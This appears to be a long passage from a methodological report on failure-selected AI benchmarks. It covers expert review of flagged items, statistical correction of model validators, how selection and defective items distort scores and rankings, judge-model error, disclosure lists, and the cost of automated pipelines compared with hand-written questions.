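Many builders prefer to send experts only the items that software or a model validator has flagged. This is an efficient way to find defects. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, reviewers read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and found as many as 42 flawed questions in a single benchmark. An expert who checked flagged questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also found 16 invalid ones that an earlier revision had missed.

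Automatic flags still miss many defects. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), each automatic signal flagged only two to four of nine questions that experts had labeled as flawed. Model validators can also have low detection rates, as the previous section showed. A builder who reviews only flagged items cannot know how many defects remain in the rest, because nobody has checked them.

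Liu and colleagues did look. Their automated audit had examined the 203 questions on which a strict test had rejected at least one model's answer, and it suspected a wrong reference query in 73 of them. The engineers reviewed all 73, along with random samples from the questions that the audit had not flagged:

| Group | Questions | Reviewed | Found defective | Estimated defects in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
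| Flagged by the audit | 73 | 73 | 40 (54.8%) | 40 |
| Examined but not flagged | 130 | 40 | 8 (20.0%) | 26 |
| No model answer rejected | 305 | 40 | 3 (7.5%) | 23 |

The last column adds up to about 89 defective questions, or 17.5% of the 508, with an interval of 12.2% to 22.8%. If the engineers had reviewed only the flagged questions, they would have found 40 defects and missed about 49. More than a tenth of the unflagged questions would still have been defective.

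The table also provides some evidence that selecting failures concentrates defects. Someone building a challenge set would start with the 203 questions on which a model's answer failed. About 66 of these (a third) are defective, compared with 7.5% of the questions on which no answer failed.

Reviewing all the flagged questions and a sample of the others is a good compromise. It took 153 reviews and found 51 defects. A random sample of 153 questions would have given about the same margin of error, 5 points, but would probably have found only about 27 defects. Weighting is essential when combining the groups, because a third of the reviewed questions were defective, nearly double the weighted estimate for the whole set.

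A builder can also sample the easiest questions. After 21 models had answered the 380 questions in the bioengineering benchmark, *BioEVAL* (2026) selected 40 for a second expert review. Twenty were the questions that the fewest models got right, and the other 20 were questions that every model got right. The experts removed two and returned 19 for revision, which is more than half of the sample. Because the sample came from the two extremes, the rate among the other 340 questions could be similar or much lower.

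### Correcting a model validator with an expert sample

A model validator can read thousands of items cheaply, and an expert sample can measure how wrong it is on average. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. For yes-or-no verdicts, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimate as

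corrected rate = p − (1/m) × Σ(Ŷ − Y)

Here *p* is the share of unreviewed items that the validator flags, and *m* is the number of items the experts reviewed. For each reviewed item, Ŷ is the validator's verdict and Y is the expert's, where 1 means defective and 0 means sound.

Suppose a builder has 3,390 items and experts review a random 300. They find 84 defective, or 28%. The validator flags 36 of those 84 and 9 sound items, or 15% of the sample, which is 13 points too low. It flags 17% of the other 3,090 items. The corrected estimate of the defect rate is 17% plus 13 points, or 30%.

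The margin of error depends on how often the validator and the experts disagree:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + Var(Ŷ − Y)/m

where *n* is the number of unreviewed items. In this example the margin is 4.9 points. The expert sample alone would have given 5.1, so reading 3,090 more items has added almost nothing. A validator that flagged 72 of the 84 defective items and only 6 sound ones would reduce the margin to 3.2 points. Matching that without a validator would take about 770 expert reviews.

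A refinement called PPI++ gives a weak validator less influence. It starts from the experts' rate and adds only part of the difference between the validator's two flagging rates. The best weight for the first validator is about 0.56, so the estimate is 28% + 0.56 × (17% − 15%), or about 29%, with a margin of 4.5 points.

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the validator's detection rate and false alarm rate directly. It would give 33% here, because it multiplies the two-point difference in flagging rates by about 2.6. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples.

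In practice, the gain can be modest. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined 30 human annotations of search results with a model's judgments and reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as 18 more annotations would have. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected model judge has its greatest advantage when the true rate is near one half, so it helps less on a benchmark with few defects.

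The correction works only if the experts review a random sample. If they review only flagged items, they see the validator's false alarms and none of the defects it missed, and the correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Even a correct estimate does not show which items are defective. In the example, the builder would know that about 1,000 of the 3,390 items are defective but could name only those the experts had found.

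### When a sample is enough

Whether experts should review every item or only a sample depends on what people will do with the score. If people will act on single items or small categories, two experts should review every item. For example, MedMistake's score for drug interactions comes from 24 questions, so each defective question can change it by about 4 points. Two experts should also review every item when someone uses the benchmark to claim that a model has a particular dangerous weakness, or to decide whether doctors may use the model. Any benchmark of a few hundred items needs the same full review, because a useful sample would include most of it.

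Checking a sample can be enough for a set of thousands of items that people use only to compare overall scores. The upper limit of the defect rate should be smaller than the smallest difference between models that the builder wants to interpret. If at most 3% of the items are defective, they cannot create a gap of more than 3 points, even if one model is marked right on all of them and the other on none. The builder still has to allow for chance differences in the models' scores.

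Small defect rates can matter when models have similar scores. About 5% of GSM8K's questions were invalid, and according to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, correcting them moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. For MedMistake-All, the upper limit on the defect rate would be about 33% even if the reviewed items were representative. Defects alone could then explain any score difference smaller than 33 percentage points, so its builders would need to review the remaining items or improve the pipeline before using the full set to rank models.

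## How to read a score on a benchmark selected for failure

The builder of a failure benchmark drops the cases that models handle well, and the score doesn't show how many there were. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that the model gets 70% of real cases wrong, even if experts have approved every item. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of difficult academic questions, the researchers tried to filter out every question that existing models could answer. The paper describes the resulting low scores as "partially by design" and warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

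Readers can partly correct a score for the selection if the builder also reports results on the dropped items. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan and published the 1,696 that at least one of seven models had answered incorrectly. Qwen3.8-27B, which took no part in the selection, scored 59.0% on the published questions and 72.0% on all 2,665, so it must have answered about 95% of the dropped ones correctly. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of searching through workplace documents, dropped the tasks that all three models in a panel had solved. Two models outside the panel solved 92–95% of a sample of the dropped tasks but only 50–59% of the tasks in the benchmark.

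Qwen's 28% error rate on the full set of Taiwan questions is still not its error rate in use, because a language model wrote the questions and real users may ask about other things. To estimate that rate directly, a builder needs a random sample of real requests and a verdict on each reply. If serious failures are too rare to show up in such a sample, the builder can estimate each failure mode separately and add them up:

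error rate in use ≈ Σ f(k) × e(k)

Here f(k) is the share of requests in which the condition for failure mode *k* arises, and e(k) is how often the model then makes the mistake. If 2 of every 1,000 patients want medication for anxiety and already take ibuprofen, and the model proposes an SSRI without a warning to 60% of them, this mode adds 1.2 errors per 1,000 consultations. A challenge set provides neither number, so the 2 in 1,000 has to come from usage records and the 60% from new cases that nobody has selected for failure. The sum leaves out failure modes that nobody has found.

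### Failures that happen by chance

Suppose that a model always fails 100 of 1,000 candidates and fails each of the other 900 one time in ten. A single trial produces about 190 failures, of which 90 happened by chance. If the builder keeps all 190 and runs the same model again, it answers 81 of those 90 correctly and scores 43%, although nothing about the model has changed. The result depends heavily on how many failures the builder requires:

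| Rule for keeping an item | Items kept | Score on the next run |
|---|---|---|
| Fails one trial | 190 | 43% |
| Fails two out of two | 109 | 7% |
| Fails three out of three | 101 | 1% |

On the full set of 1,000 candidates, the model's accuracy is 81% in every row. In general, if *p* is the probability that the model fails an item, and the builder keeps the items it fails *k* times in a row, the expected score on the next run is

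Σ pᵏ(1 − p) / Σ pᵏ

with both sums taken over all the candidates. Three trials cost less than one might expect, because only the failures need another run. In the example, that makes 1,000 + 190 + 109 runs, or 1,299.

Real models can be less consistent than the one in this example. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a scientific simulator, GPT-5.1 attempted the same 200 questions four times. It got 42 right every time and 40 wrong every time, and its results on the other 118 varied. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent attempted 32 scenarios five times and failed 17 of them at least once, but only one every time. Results can vary even with the temperature set to 0, which should make a model's output more repeatable. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at that setting.

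Some kinds of mistake recur more than others. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested agents that answer causal questions by analyzing data. Failures in data analysis recurred in all three runs 51.9% of the time, compared with 35.6% for failures of reasoning and 8.3% for failures in using tools. A builder who tests each candidate only once will therefore collect too many tool errors.

Reading the record of a failed run is no substitute for repeating the run. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) examines software that predicts whether a coding agent is about to fail. The predictions mostly reflected the task's difficulty and the model attempting it, and could not identify the runs in which a capable model had gone wrong.

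Requiring three failures out of three has a drawback too. An item that the model fails half the time has only a one-in-eight chance of entering the benchmark, yet a model that omits a bleeding warning for half of its patients is dangerous. The builder could keep such items in a separate group and publish how often the model failed each one.

The target model's score should come from new runs, not the ones used to select the items, where some of its failures may have been bad luck. Leaderboards have the opposite problem, because the model in first place has usually had some good luck. To measure this, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) chooses the leading models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scores them on the other half.

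Running a model many times on the same items adds little precision to its score. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%, because most of the uncertainty came from which problems the benchmark included. Two or three runs were enough to estimate how much the results vary by chance.

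### Models that helped select the items

MedMistake kept an item if either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed it. GPT-5 later scored 44% on the accepted items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20%. Selection does not explain this gap, because the replication test dropped only candidates that both models had handled correctly, so each lost the same number of correct answers. Selection may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than models that were not used in the test, such as Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 32%.

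A rough way to remove the effect is to score Gemini only on the 120 items that GPT-5 failed, because most of these would have entered the benchmark even without Gemini. Gemini passed 42 items in all, and GPT-5 also passed at least four of those, so Gemini passed at most 38 of the 120, or 32%. By the same calculation, GPT-5 passed at most 53% of the items that Gemini failed.

GPT-5.2's score on the whole benchmark is also 53%. Proniakin and colleagues suggest that it is a sign of progress when newer versions pass items that older ones failed, but choosing items that GPT-5 failed could account for much of the nine-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. A better comparison would use the published item-by-item results to score both models on the items that Gemini failed.

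With more target models, each one has less influence. Huang and colleagues repeated their selection with one model left out at a time, which makes it possible to see what taking part cost each of six models:

| Model | All 2,665 questions | Questions selected without this model | Published questions, selected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
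| Nemotron Super 120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% |

The last two columns differ by one to six points. The difference comes entirely from questions that only the model in that row got wrong. Llama lost the most points because it alone failed 191 questions. A builder can limit the effect by capping the number of questions that only one target model failed.

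Selecting against one model may also show very little about a stronger one. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, worked with 11,990 exam questions for Ukrainian judges and wanted to remove those that a model could answer from the four options alone. After Claude Haiku 4.5 was used for the filtering, it scored 20.4% on the remaining questions when shown only the options, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same test, so testing only Haiku would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved.

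The best remedy is to use several target models from different developers and report their scores separately from those of held-out models, such as the two in the AutoBenchmark runs.

### Does the ranking survive?

The evidence on rankings is limited but mostly encouraging. In the OpenTWBench experiment, the six models kept their order when each was left out of the selection, except that Gemma 3 moved 0.2 points ahead of Nemotron. The paper reports that the rankings match everywhere, which misses this exception, but a difference that small is weak evidence for either order.

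A comparison between a target model and a held-out one is less reliable. Gemma 4 was 1.9 points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B on all 2,665 Taiwan questions. They tied at 59.0% on the published questions, and Gemma's part in the selection had lowered its score by 2.3 points. The gap at the top of the *AGORA* leaderboard, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 54.7%, is open to a similar doubt because GPT-5.5, unlike Gemini, was in the panel that decided which tasks were too easy.

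Rankings may hold in one subject but not in another. In BenchBench, Zheng and colleagues had language models design whole benchmarks, then compared the ranking from each one with a reference ranking. Agreement varied sharply between subjects and languages. The questions were not selected for failure, so this evidence is indirect, but it is a good reason not to assume that one successful check covers a whole benchmark. Many differences between neighboring ranks also mean little. In Zhou's study, 12 of the 15 differences between adjacent models could have been due to chance.

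### What defective items do to a score

If a share *q* of the items are defective and the grader marks every answer to them wrong, a model that scores *s* on the valid items will score (1 − *q*)*s* on the whole benchmark. MedMistake's experts rejected 28% of the items they reviewed. If that share of defective items were left in, GPT-5.2's score would fall from 53% to 38% and Mistral Large's from 13% to 9%. No model could score above 72%. The ranking would stay the same, but the gap between these two models would shrink from 40 points to 29.

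In practice, models get some defective items "right", because they share the mistake in the reference answer, find a shortcut or have seen the answer before. If *r* is the share of defective items on which a model gets credit, then

observed score = (1 − q)s + qr

If *r* is about the same for all models, defects change only the scores and the size of the gaps between them, but if *r* differs between models, defects can also change the ranking. Suppose again that *q* is 28%, and that one model's true score is 53% and another's is 50%. The weaker model will score higher on the benchmark if its *r* is more than about 8 points higher than the stronger model's.

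Humanity's Last Exam shows the effect on a real benchmark. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had incorrect or unphysical reference answers. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had experts repair flawed questions and answers in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Seven models scored 8–20% on these items before the repair and 43–52% afterwards. Their scores on the whole benchmark rose by 8 to 11.5 points. The models' ranking did not change, though Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

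Correcting labels can also take points away. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that its builders screened for failures. When the researchers accepted corrected labels alongside the original ones, the best of 103 models improved from 62.5% to 70.5%. When they accepted only labels for things in the picture, the same model's score on the images with such a label rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained credit for 26% of its earlier errors but lost credit for 13% of its earlier successes, where it had named things that weren't in the picture. No model in the top ten moved more than two places.

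Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, found that removing tasks with suspected defects raised average scores by nearly 10% on each of two coding benchmarks and changed the rankings. But part of the rise may come from removing difficult tasks that had no defects, because a model flagged the tasks, and model validators tend to flag items that are hard for other models.

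### Right or wrong, according to a judge model

A judge model makes two kinds of error. If it rejects a share *f* of correct replies and accepts a share *g* of wrong ones, then

observed score = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g

If the judge rejects 5% of correct replies (*f*) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (*g*), a true score of 80% appears as 78%, but a true score of 30% appears as 35.5%. Most replies on a failure benchmark are wrong, so a lenient judge distorts the scores more than a strict one. When physicians check a sample of the verdicts, the sample should include many replies that the judge accepted.

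If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, its errors don't change the models' ranking. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports that switching to a judge from another model family changed the scores but not the ranking. It therefore keeps the judge fixed along with the benchmark. But in *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, the second- and third-ranked of five models swapped places when people corrected the judge's errors.

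Simple faults in reading the answers can do much more damage. Huang and colleagues originally illustrated the answer format with a Chinese ordinal instead of a letter from A to D. Mistral Large copied the ordinals, which the grader could not read, and came last with 58.2%. Once the instructions named the four letters, it came first with 83.9%. Qwen3.8-27B lost only 17 of 60,389 answers to the same fault. A sudden rise in unreadable answers from one model is therefore a reason to check the grader before drawing conclusions about the model.

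A pass-or-fail score also hides partial improvement. If a safety plan needs five elements, a model that used to include one and now includes four still fails the item. For such items, the benchmark's builder could publish the share of required elements in each reply alongside the pass-or-fail score.

### Newer models and old failures

OpenTWBench's developers froze their selection of questions on August 24, 2026, when the models they had used to make it scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. By October 14, the leaderboard had 108 models. Of these, 22 had scored above 74.6%, and the best had reached 91.6%. Huang and colleagues argue that the questions still separate models well, but that any claim about how hard the questions are should include a date.

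A newer model can pass most of the questions an older model failed without being any better overall. Suppose two models each fail 10% of the questions in a subject, and their failures are unrelated. On a benchmark of the older model's consistent failures, the older model scores near zero and the newer one scores about 90%. A benchmark of the newer model's consistent failures would give the opposite result. To measure progress, the builder has to search both models for failures with the same budget and test each model on both sets.

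The items lose their value as a test once developers train on them, because a model can then pass by remembering the answers. The same MedMistake items therefore cannot serve for both training and testing, although Proniakin and colleagues suggest them for both. Testing a model on new versions of the questions can reveal heavy exposure to the originals. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), two models deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell by 10 and 17 places when tested on paraphrases. Two models with lighter exposure moved much less, and one rose by a place, so a model that passes this check may still have seen the questions.

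Wrong reference answers can help detect memorization, since a model that gives the same wrong answer may have memorized it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. When the researchers corrected 211 labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5, which suggests that it had not simply learned the old labels.

A builder who wants to offer training data can publish some of the items in each failure mode and keep the rest private. The builder should also keep some failure modes entirely private, to test whether training on one kind of mistake helps with others.

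### What to disclose

Much of this is easy to report. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), for example, names the three models that its developers used to find the hardest tasks and states that they started from 599 candidates. A published failure benchmark should disclose:

- where the raw material came from, and whether anyone knows how often such cases arise in use;
- the number of candidates before and after each step, with some results on the dropped ones;
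- the exact version of every target model, the date of the selection, and whether one model or all of them had to fail;
- the number of trials per candidate, and how often each target model failed each item;
- which models wrote, validated and graded the items;
- the number of items in each failure mode, including near-duplicates;
- who reviewed the items, what they saw, how they chose any sample, how often they agreed and what share they accepted;
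- an estimated defect rate for the published items, with its margin of error;
- the judge model's version and instructions, its two error rates on replies that people have graded, and the share of answers it could not read;
- separate scores for target models and held-out models, with margins of error;
- item-by-item results and the models' replies, so that others can regrade them after a correction;
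- which items are public, whether developers may train on them, and when the builder plans to search for failures again.

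## What a pipeline costs compared with a benchmark written by hand

An automated pipeline can produce a test question for less than a cent, while *Humanity's Last Exam* offered $500,000 in prizes for a set that now has 2,500 questions, or $200 each. But the pipeline's figure covers only calls to language models, and usually no expert has read the question. A fair comparison would use the cost of a question that experts have accepted.

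### What the low prices pay for

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) spent $16.86 on 1,054 puzzles for *A2RBench*, in which a model has to infer a rule from examples and apply it. One rule swaps two cells in every two-by-two block of a grid. A language model writes each rule as a program and writes a second program that reverses it. The software keeps the rule only if the second program restores every original input, and a judge model removes trivial rules.

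The average cost is $0.016 per puzzle, but most of the money went on the 72 original rules, which cost $0.19 each. The 631 puzzles that apply those rules to new inputs cost half a cent each, and the other 351, which are copies with the symbols swapped, cost almost nothing. If only different rules count, the total comes to $0.23 per rule, about 15 times the average cost per puzzle.

The cost also excludes the work of the people who picked 20 existing rules to inspire the first new ones. The reversal test does not show that a puzzle has only one reasonable answer. Ma and colleagues point out that several rules can fit the same examples, so a judge model has to check whether the examples are sufficient.

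*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that updates a multiple-choice benchmark about images. The pipeline collects recent pictures from the web and writes a question, an answer and a plan for reaching it. Tools such as object detectors carry out the plan, and a model that cannot see the picture has to reach the same answer from their output. An update of 5,900 questions takes one to two hours and costs about $30.

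People then checked three random samples, each containing 10% of the images in each task, and found 96.06% of the answers correct. At that rate, about 230 of the 5,900 answers are wrong. The best of the six models tested scored 83.1%, so wrong answers could account for nearly a quarter of its apparent failures. If each of the roughly 1,770 checks took a minute and the checkers earned $20 an hour, the checking would cost about $590, or 20 times the price of the update.

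*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the cheapest of these pipelines, which writes questions from the day's news. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,350 questions for $2.48 and checked them for another $1.73. The paper gives 2,350 as both the number of raw questions and the size of the finished set, so it is unclear how many the check removed. Doctoral students found 92% of 200 questions clear, and all the answers in a separate sample matched the news articles. One question the students rejected was when the boxer George Foreman was born, which a model can answer without reading recent news.

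| Benchmark | Model costs | Items | Cost per item | Human work not in the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2RBench | $16.86 | 1,054 | $0.016 | Choosing 20 starting rules |
| MMBench-Live | About $30 | 5,900 | $0.005 | Checking answers in three 10% samples |
| OKBench | $4.21 | 2,350 | $0.002 | Checking 200 questions for clarity and a sample of answers |

Li and colleagues accept a little noise so that anyone can generate a benchmark on any day. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a challenge set would contain a higher proportion of defective items. All three pipelines also have an advantage over MedMistake, because software can compute the answer or a model can look it up.

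### What people cost

Ma and colleagues compare their pipeline's cost of $0.016 per problem with $25–50 for ARC, a set of visual puzzles, and $8–12 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. No costs were published for either benchmark, so the ARC and GSM8K figures are estimates that assume $50 an hour and, for ARC, 30 to 60 minutes per puzzle. Liu and colleagues draw on other papers to estimate that building a set of about 6,000 items by hand would take one to two months of work and cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. At $10,000, that would be less than $2 per item.

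Questions that only specialists can write cost far more. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from over 500 institutions contributed to Humanity's Last Exam and competed for its prize fund. The fund works out to $200 per question, but this is not a wage and is a poor measure of how long the work took. It also excludes the organizers' time, and contributors had the further incentive of being named in the paper.

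The questions that existing models had failed went through two stages of expert review, and the organizers later invited the public to report errors. Scale AI, which built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, describes a further audit of questions whose answers might be easy to find online. People checked each of these questions by hand, removed those that a web search could answer, and replaced some of them from a reserve.

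Paying experts to write the questions did not remove the need to check them. Reviewers still found many wrong reference answers after publication, as the previous section described. The two organizations have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis used in October 2026. The original prize fund comes to $500 for each of those questions, before the cost of the refinement.

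*EternalMath* (2026), which turns mathematical theorems into problems with the help of code, contrasts its model costs with this prize fund. It argues that automation reduces human labor to "audit-level oversight". But this compares computing costs with payments to people, and the mathematicians who do the auditing also have to be paid.

### The cost of an accepted item

For a pipeline that searches for failures, the cost per accepted item is

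(g/r + h) / v

Here *g* is the cost of producing one candidate, *r* is the share of candidates that pass the replication test, *h* is the cost of one expert review, and *v* is the validity rate. Dividing *g* by *r* gives the model cost per item that reaches an expert. Dividing the sum *g*/*r* + *h* by *v* adds the cost of items the expert rejects.

In MedMistake, *r* was 0.484 and *v* was 0.719. Proniakin and colleagues published no costs, so the other two values have to be assumptions. Suppose that a candidate costs $0.20 and that a physician who earns $150 an hour spends ten minutes on each review, which makes *h* $25. Then

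(0.20/0.484 + 25) / 0.719 ≈ $35

The physician accounts for more than 98% of the cost of each accepted item. Each accepted item requires nearly three candidates, which together cost only $0.58 at $0.20 each. A simulated consultation may well cost more than $0.20 to produce and judge, but even at $2 per candidate, the total per accepted item would be only about $41.

Review time and the validity rate matter much more. With the same $0.20 per candidate and $150 an hour, an accepted item costs:

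| Validity rate | 5-minute review | 10-minute review | 20-minute review | 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $14 | $28 | $56 | $84 |
| 72% | $18 | $35 | $70 | $105 |
| 50% | $26 | $51 | $101 | $151 |
| 30% | $43 | $85 | $168 | $251 |

The 20-minute column also gives the cost of two physicians spending ten minutes each on an item, if the validity rate stays the same. That rate will usually fall, because either physician can reject the item.

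The table shows why spending more on the automated steps can save money overall. Suppose better prompts and an extra model check triple the cost of a candidate to $0.60 but raise the validity rate from 72% to 90%. With a ten-minute review, the cost per accepted item falls from $35 to about $29. If the extra check also discards many of the sound items that models fail, the saving disappears because the builder has to produce more candidates, and the benchmark may end up easier.

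At these prices, producing MedMistake's 7,010 candidates would cost about $1,400. Having one physician review all 3,390 replicated items would cost about $85,000, while the experts' 299 reviews would cost about $7,500. The difference helps explain why a team might publish a large unreviewed set alongside a small reviewed one.

The formula leaves out the cost of building the pipeline. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs 200 hours to write and test it, that adds $20,000. This comes to about $95 per item for 211 items, far more than the physician's time costs, but only about $7 per item for 3,000. The formula also excludes the hours experts spend on the specification and on removing near-duplicates.

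### When writing by hand is cheaper

A hand-written challenge set has a similar formula:

(w/s + h) / u

Here *w* is the cost of writing a draft, *s* is the share of drafts that the target model fails, and *u* is the share of reviewed drafts that experts accept. In the best case for writing by hand, both shares are 100% and an item costs *w* + *h*. With the $25 review from the example, writing by hand is cheaper than the pipeline's $35 per item only if a draft costs less than about $10, or four minutes of a physician's time.

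If the small model costs are ignored, and writing and reviewing cost the same per hour, the general condition is

writing time < review time × (1/v − 1)

At a validity rate of 72%, writing questions by hand is cheaper than using the pipeline only if a physician can write a question in less than 39% of the time it takes to review one. At 50%, writing has to be quicker than reviewing, and at 30%, it can take up to 2.3 times as long.

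Proniakin and colleagues claim that checking a question is quicker than writing one, but they report no hours to support this. The pipeline can save money even if the difference is small, because a careful builder also has hand-written questions reviewed. If more than half of the pipeline's questions are valid, its running costs are lower even when writing a question takes only as long as checking one.

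If a builder trusts the writers and skips that review, the writers can spend longer on each question, and writing by hand is still cheaper if a question takes less than about 14 minutes. The errors in Humanity's Last Exam are a good reason not to rely on the writers alone, since experts had both written and reviewed its questions.

Writing questions by hand costs more when models must fail them. In Adversarial NLI, people confirmed a model error on fewer than 10% of the examples that writers submitted, and the models were much weaker than current ones. If one draft in ten succeeds and each takes a physician ten minutes, the writing alone costs $250 per item. A writer who already knows a model's weaknesses could succeed much more often.

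A more thorough review makes rejected items more expensive. Suppose the review takes 30 minutes because the physician first writes down what a good reply must contain, which is already much of the work of writing a question. At a validity rate of 72%, the pipeline's cost rises to $105 per accepted item, and writing by hand is cheaper if a question takes up to 12 minutes to write, rather than up to four.

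The number of items often decides which method is cheaper. If writing a question takes an hour, a hand-written item costs $175 including review, and the pipeline saves about $140 per item. It then recovers the assumed $20,000 engineering cost after about 143 items. If writing takes 15 minutes, the pipeline saves only $27 per item and recovers that cost after about 740 items. For a single benchmark of 200 questions, a few experts with a clear brief may be cheaper. A pipeline makes more sense for a builder who needs thousands of items or plans to repeat the search for every new generation of models.

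### What ten annotators noticed and a testing agent did not

A cheap pipeline is good value only if it finds the failures that matter. In *Agent-Testing Agent*, Komoravolu and Mrini (2026) compared an automated tester with ten professional annotators. Both tested two agents, one that plans trips and one that writes Wikipedia-style articles.

The automated tester reads the agent's code, asks the agent's developer questions and searches the web for problems in similar systems. It then draws up a list of likely weaknesses, which the developer can correct. For each weakness, it plays a series of users, making the conversation harder after a success and easier after a failure. Each annotator invented three users per agent, talked to the agent as those users and rated it by the same criteria.

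A run of the tester on one agent took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $3. The annotators' round took ten days, including scheduling. At $20 an hour, it cost an estimated $1,600 for both agents, or $800 each. The $3 figure is doubtful, because the token counts and prices in the paper give $87 to $144 per run, or 9 to 14 cents if the prices listed per thousand tokens are really per million. The tester is much cheaper in either case, although none of these figures includes the developer's time.

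Komoravolu and Mrini conclude that the tester found more diverse failures than the annotators. Their results for the travel planner are less clear:

| Possible problem | Annotators who reported it | Planner's score from the tester (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting or contradicting earlier details | 7 | 7.2 |
| Tone | 5 | Not covered |
| Handling of constraints | 5 | 6.3 |
| Structure and formatting | 2 | Not covered |
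| Speed | 1 | 6.9 |
| Unsafe or illegal requests | 0 | 5.8 |
| Ambiguous references | 0 | 8.2 |
| Changes of topic | 0 | 8.7 |
| Nonsensical input | 0 | 8.7 |
| Contradictory demands | 0 | 8.9 |

The tester covered eight kinds of problem and the annotators reported five. Higher scores are better, and the planner scored above 8 on four of the five kinds that only the tester covered, so the tester's wider coverage doesn't show that it found more failures. The evidence is better for the article writer, which scored 3.5 on contradictory demands and 5.6 on overconfidence, two problems that no annotator had reported.

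The tester missed problems with tone in both agents, although five annotators complained about it in the planner and three in the article writer. It also gave the article writer a score of 7.6 for structure and formatting, which six annotators had criticized. Komoravolu and Mrini suggest using the tester for quick, detailed searches and people to judge tone and style.

Cutting back the search for failures can also hide them. When the researchers removed code analysis and web search from the tester, the article writer's score for keeping track of context rose from 4.3 to 8.5. Four annotators had reported problems with context tracking, so the higher score would have been misleading.

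Reviewers who see only finished candidates cannot fill such gaps, because a failure the search never finds produces no candidate. A builder can reduce the risk by paying a few people to use the target model freely before the pipeline runs. At the annotators' rate, 20 hours would cost $400, and the search could start from the problems they report.

### Generated questions that clinicians preferred

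In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for the quality of generated medical questions. They built their benchmark from an American guideline on lung cancer and the research behind it. Language models write questions at four levels, from recalling a fact to making a decision where evidence is lacking, such as how to manage a suspicious lung nodule during pregnancy. An agent then searches the same sources and writes the grading criteria. The published sample has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria.

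Clinicians compared generated questions with human-written ones and chose the version that better represented the intended concept. They preferred the generated version in more than half of the cases, even though ties counted against it. This is encouraging, but Chen and colleagues do not give the exact share, the number of comparisons or the number of clinicians, and a bare majority in a small sample could easily be due to chance.

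Validating a benchmark with this comparison also takes a lot of human work. Chen and colleagues write that they kept only questions that passed both the comparison and an automatic check of the reasoning level. If that is literally true, someone had to write a rival version of every question, and the automation saved no writing. A builder could instead compare a small sample to decide whether the generated questions are good enough to continue with.

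People may prefer a question even if its grading criteria are wrong. Chen and colleagues also report 90% agreement with five senior clinicians, which their abstract presents as evidence of the questions' quality. But according to the methods section, this figure measures how well the judge models' verdicts matched the clinicians'. The models and clinicians could agree on whether an answer meets a criterion even if that criterion requires the wrong treatment.

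Chen and colleagues criticize HealthBench, a medical benchmark with human-written criteria, as subjective and difficult to scale. Their own pipeline writes the criteria automatically, but people still have to check them, and they call human validation "essential" for clinical safety. Each question has about 18 criteria, so a physician who spent 30 seconds on each criterion would need nine minutes per question. Checking all 1,691 criteria would take about 14 hours and cost roughly $2,100 at $150 an hour.
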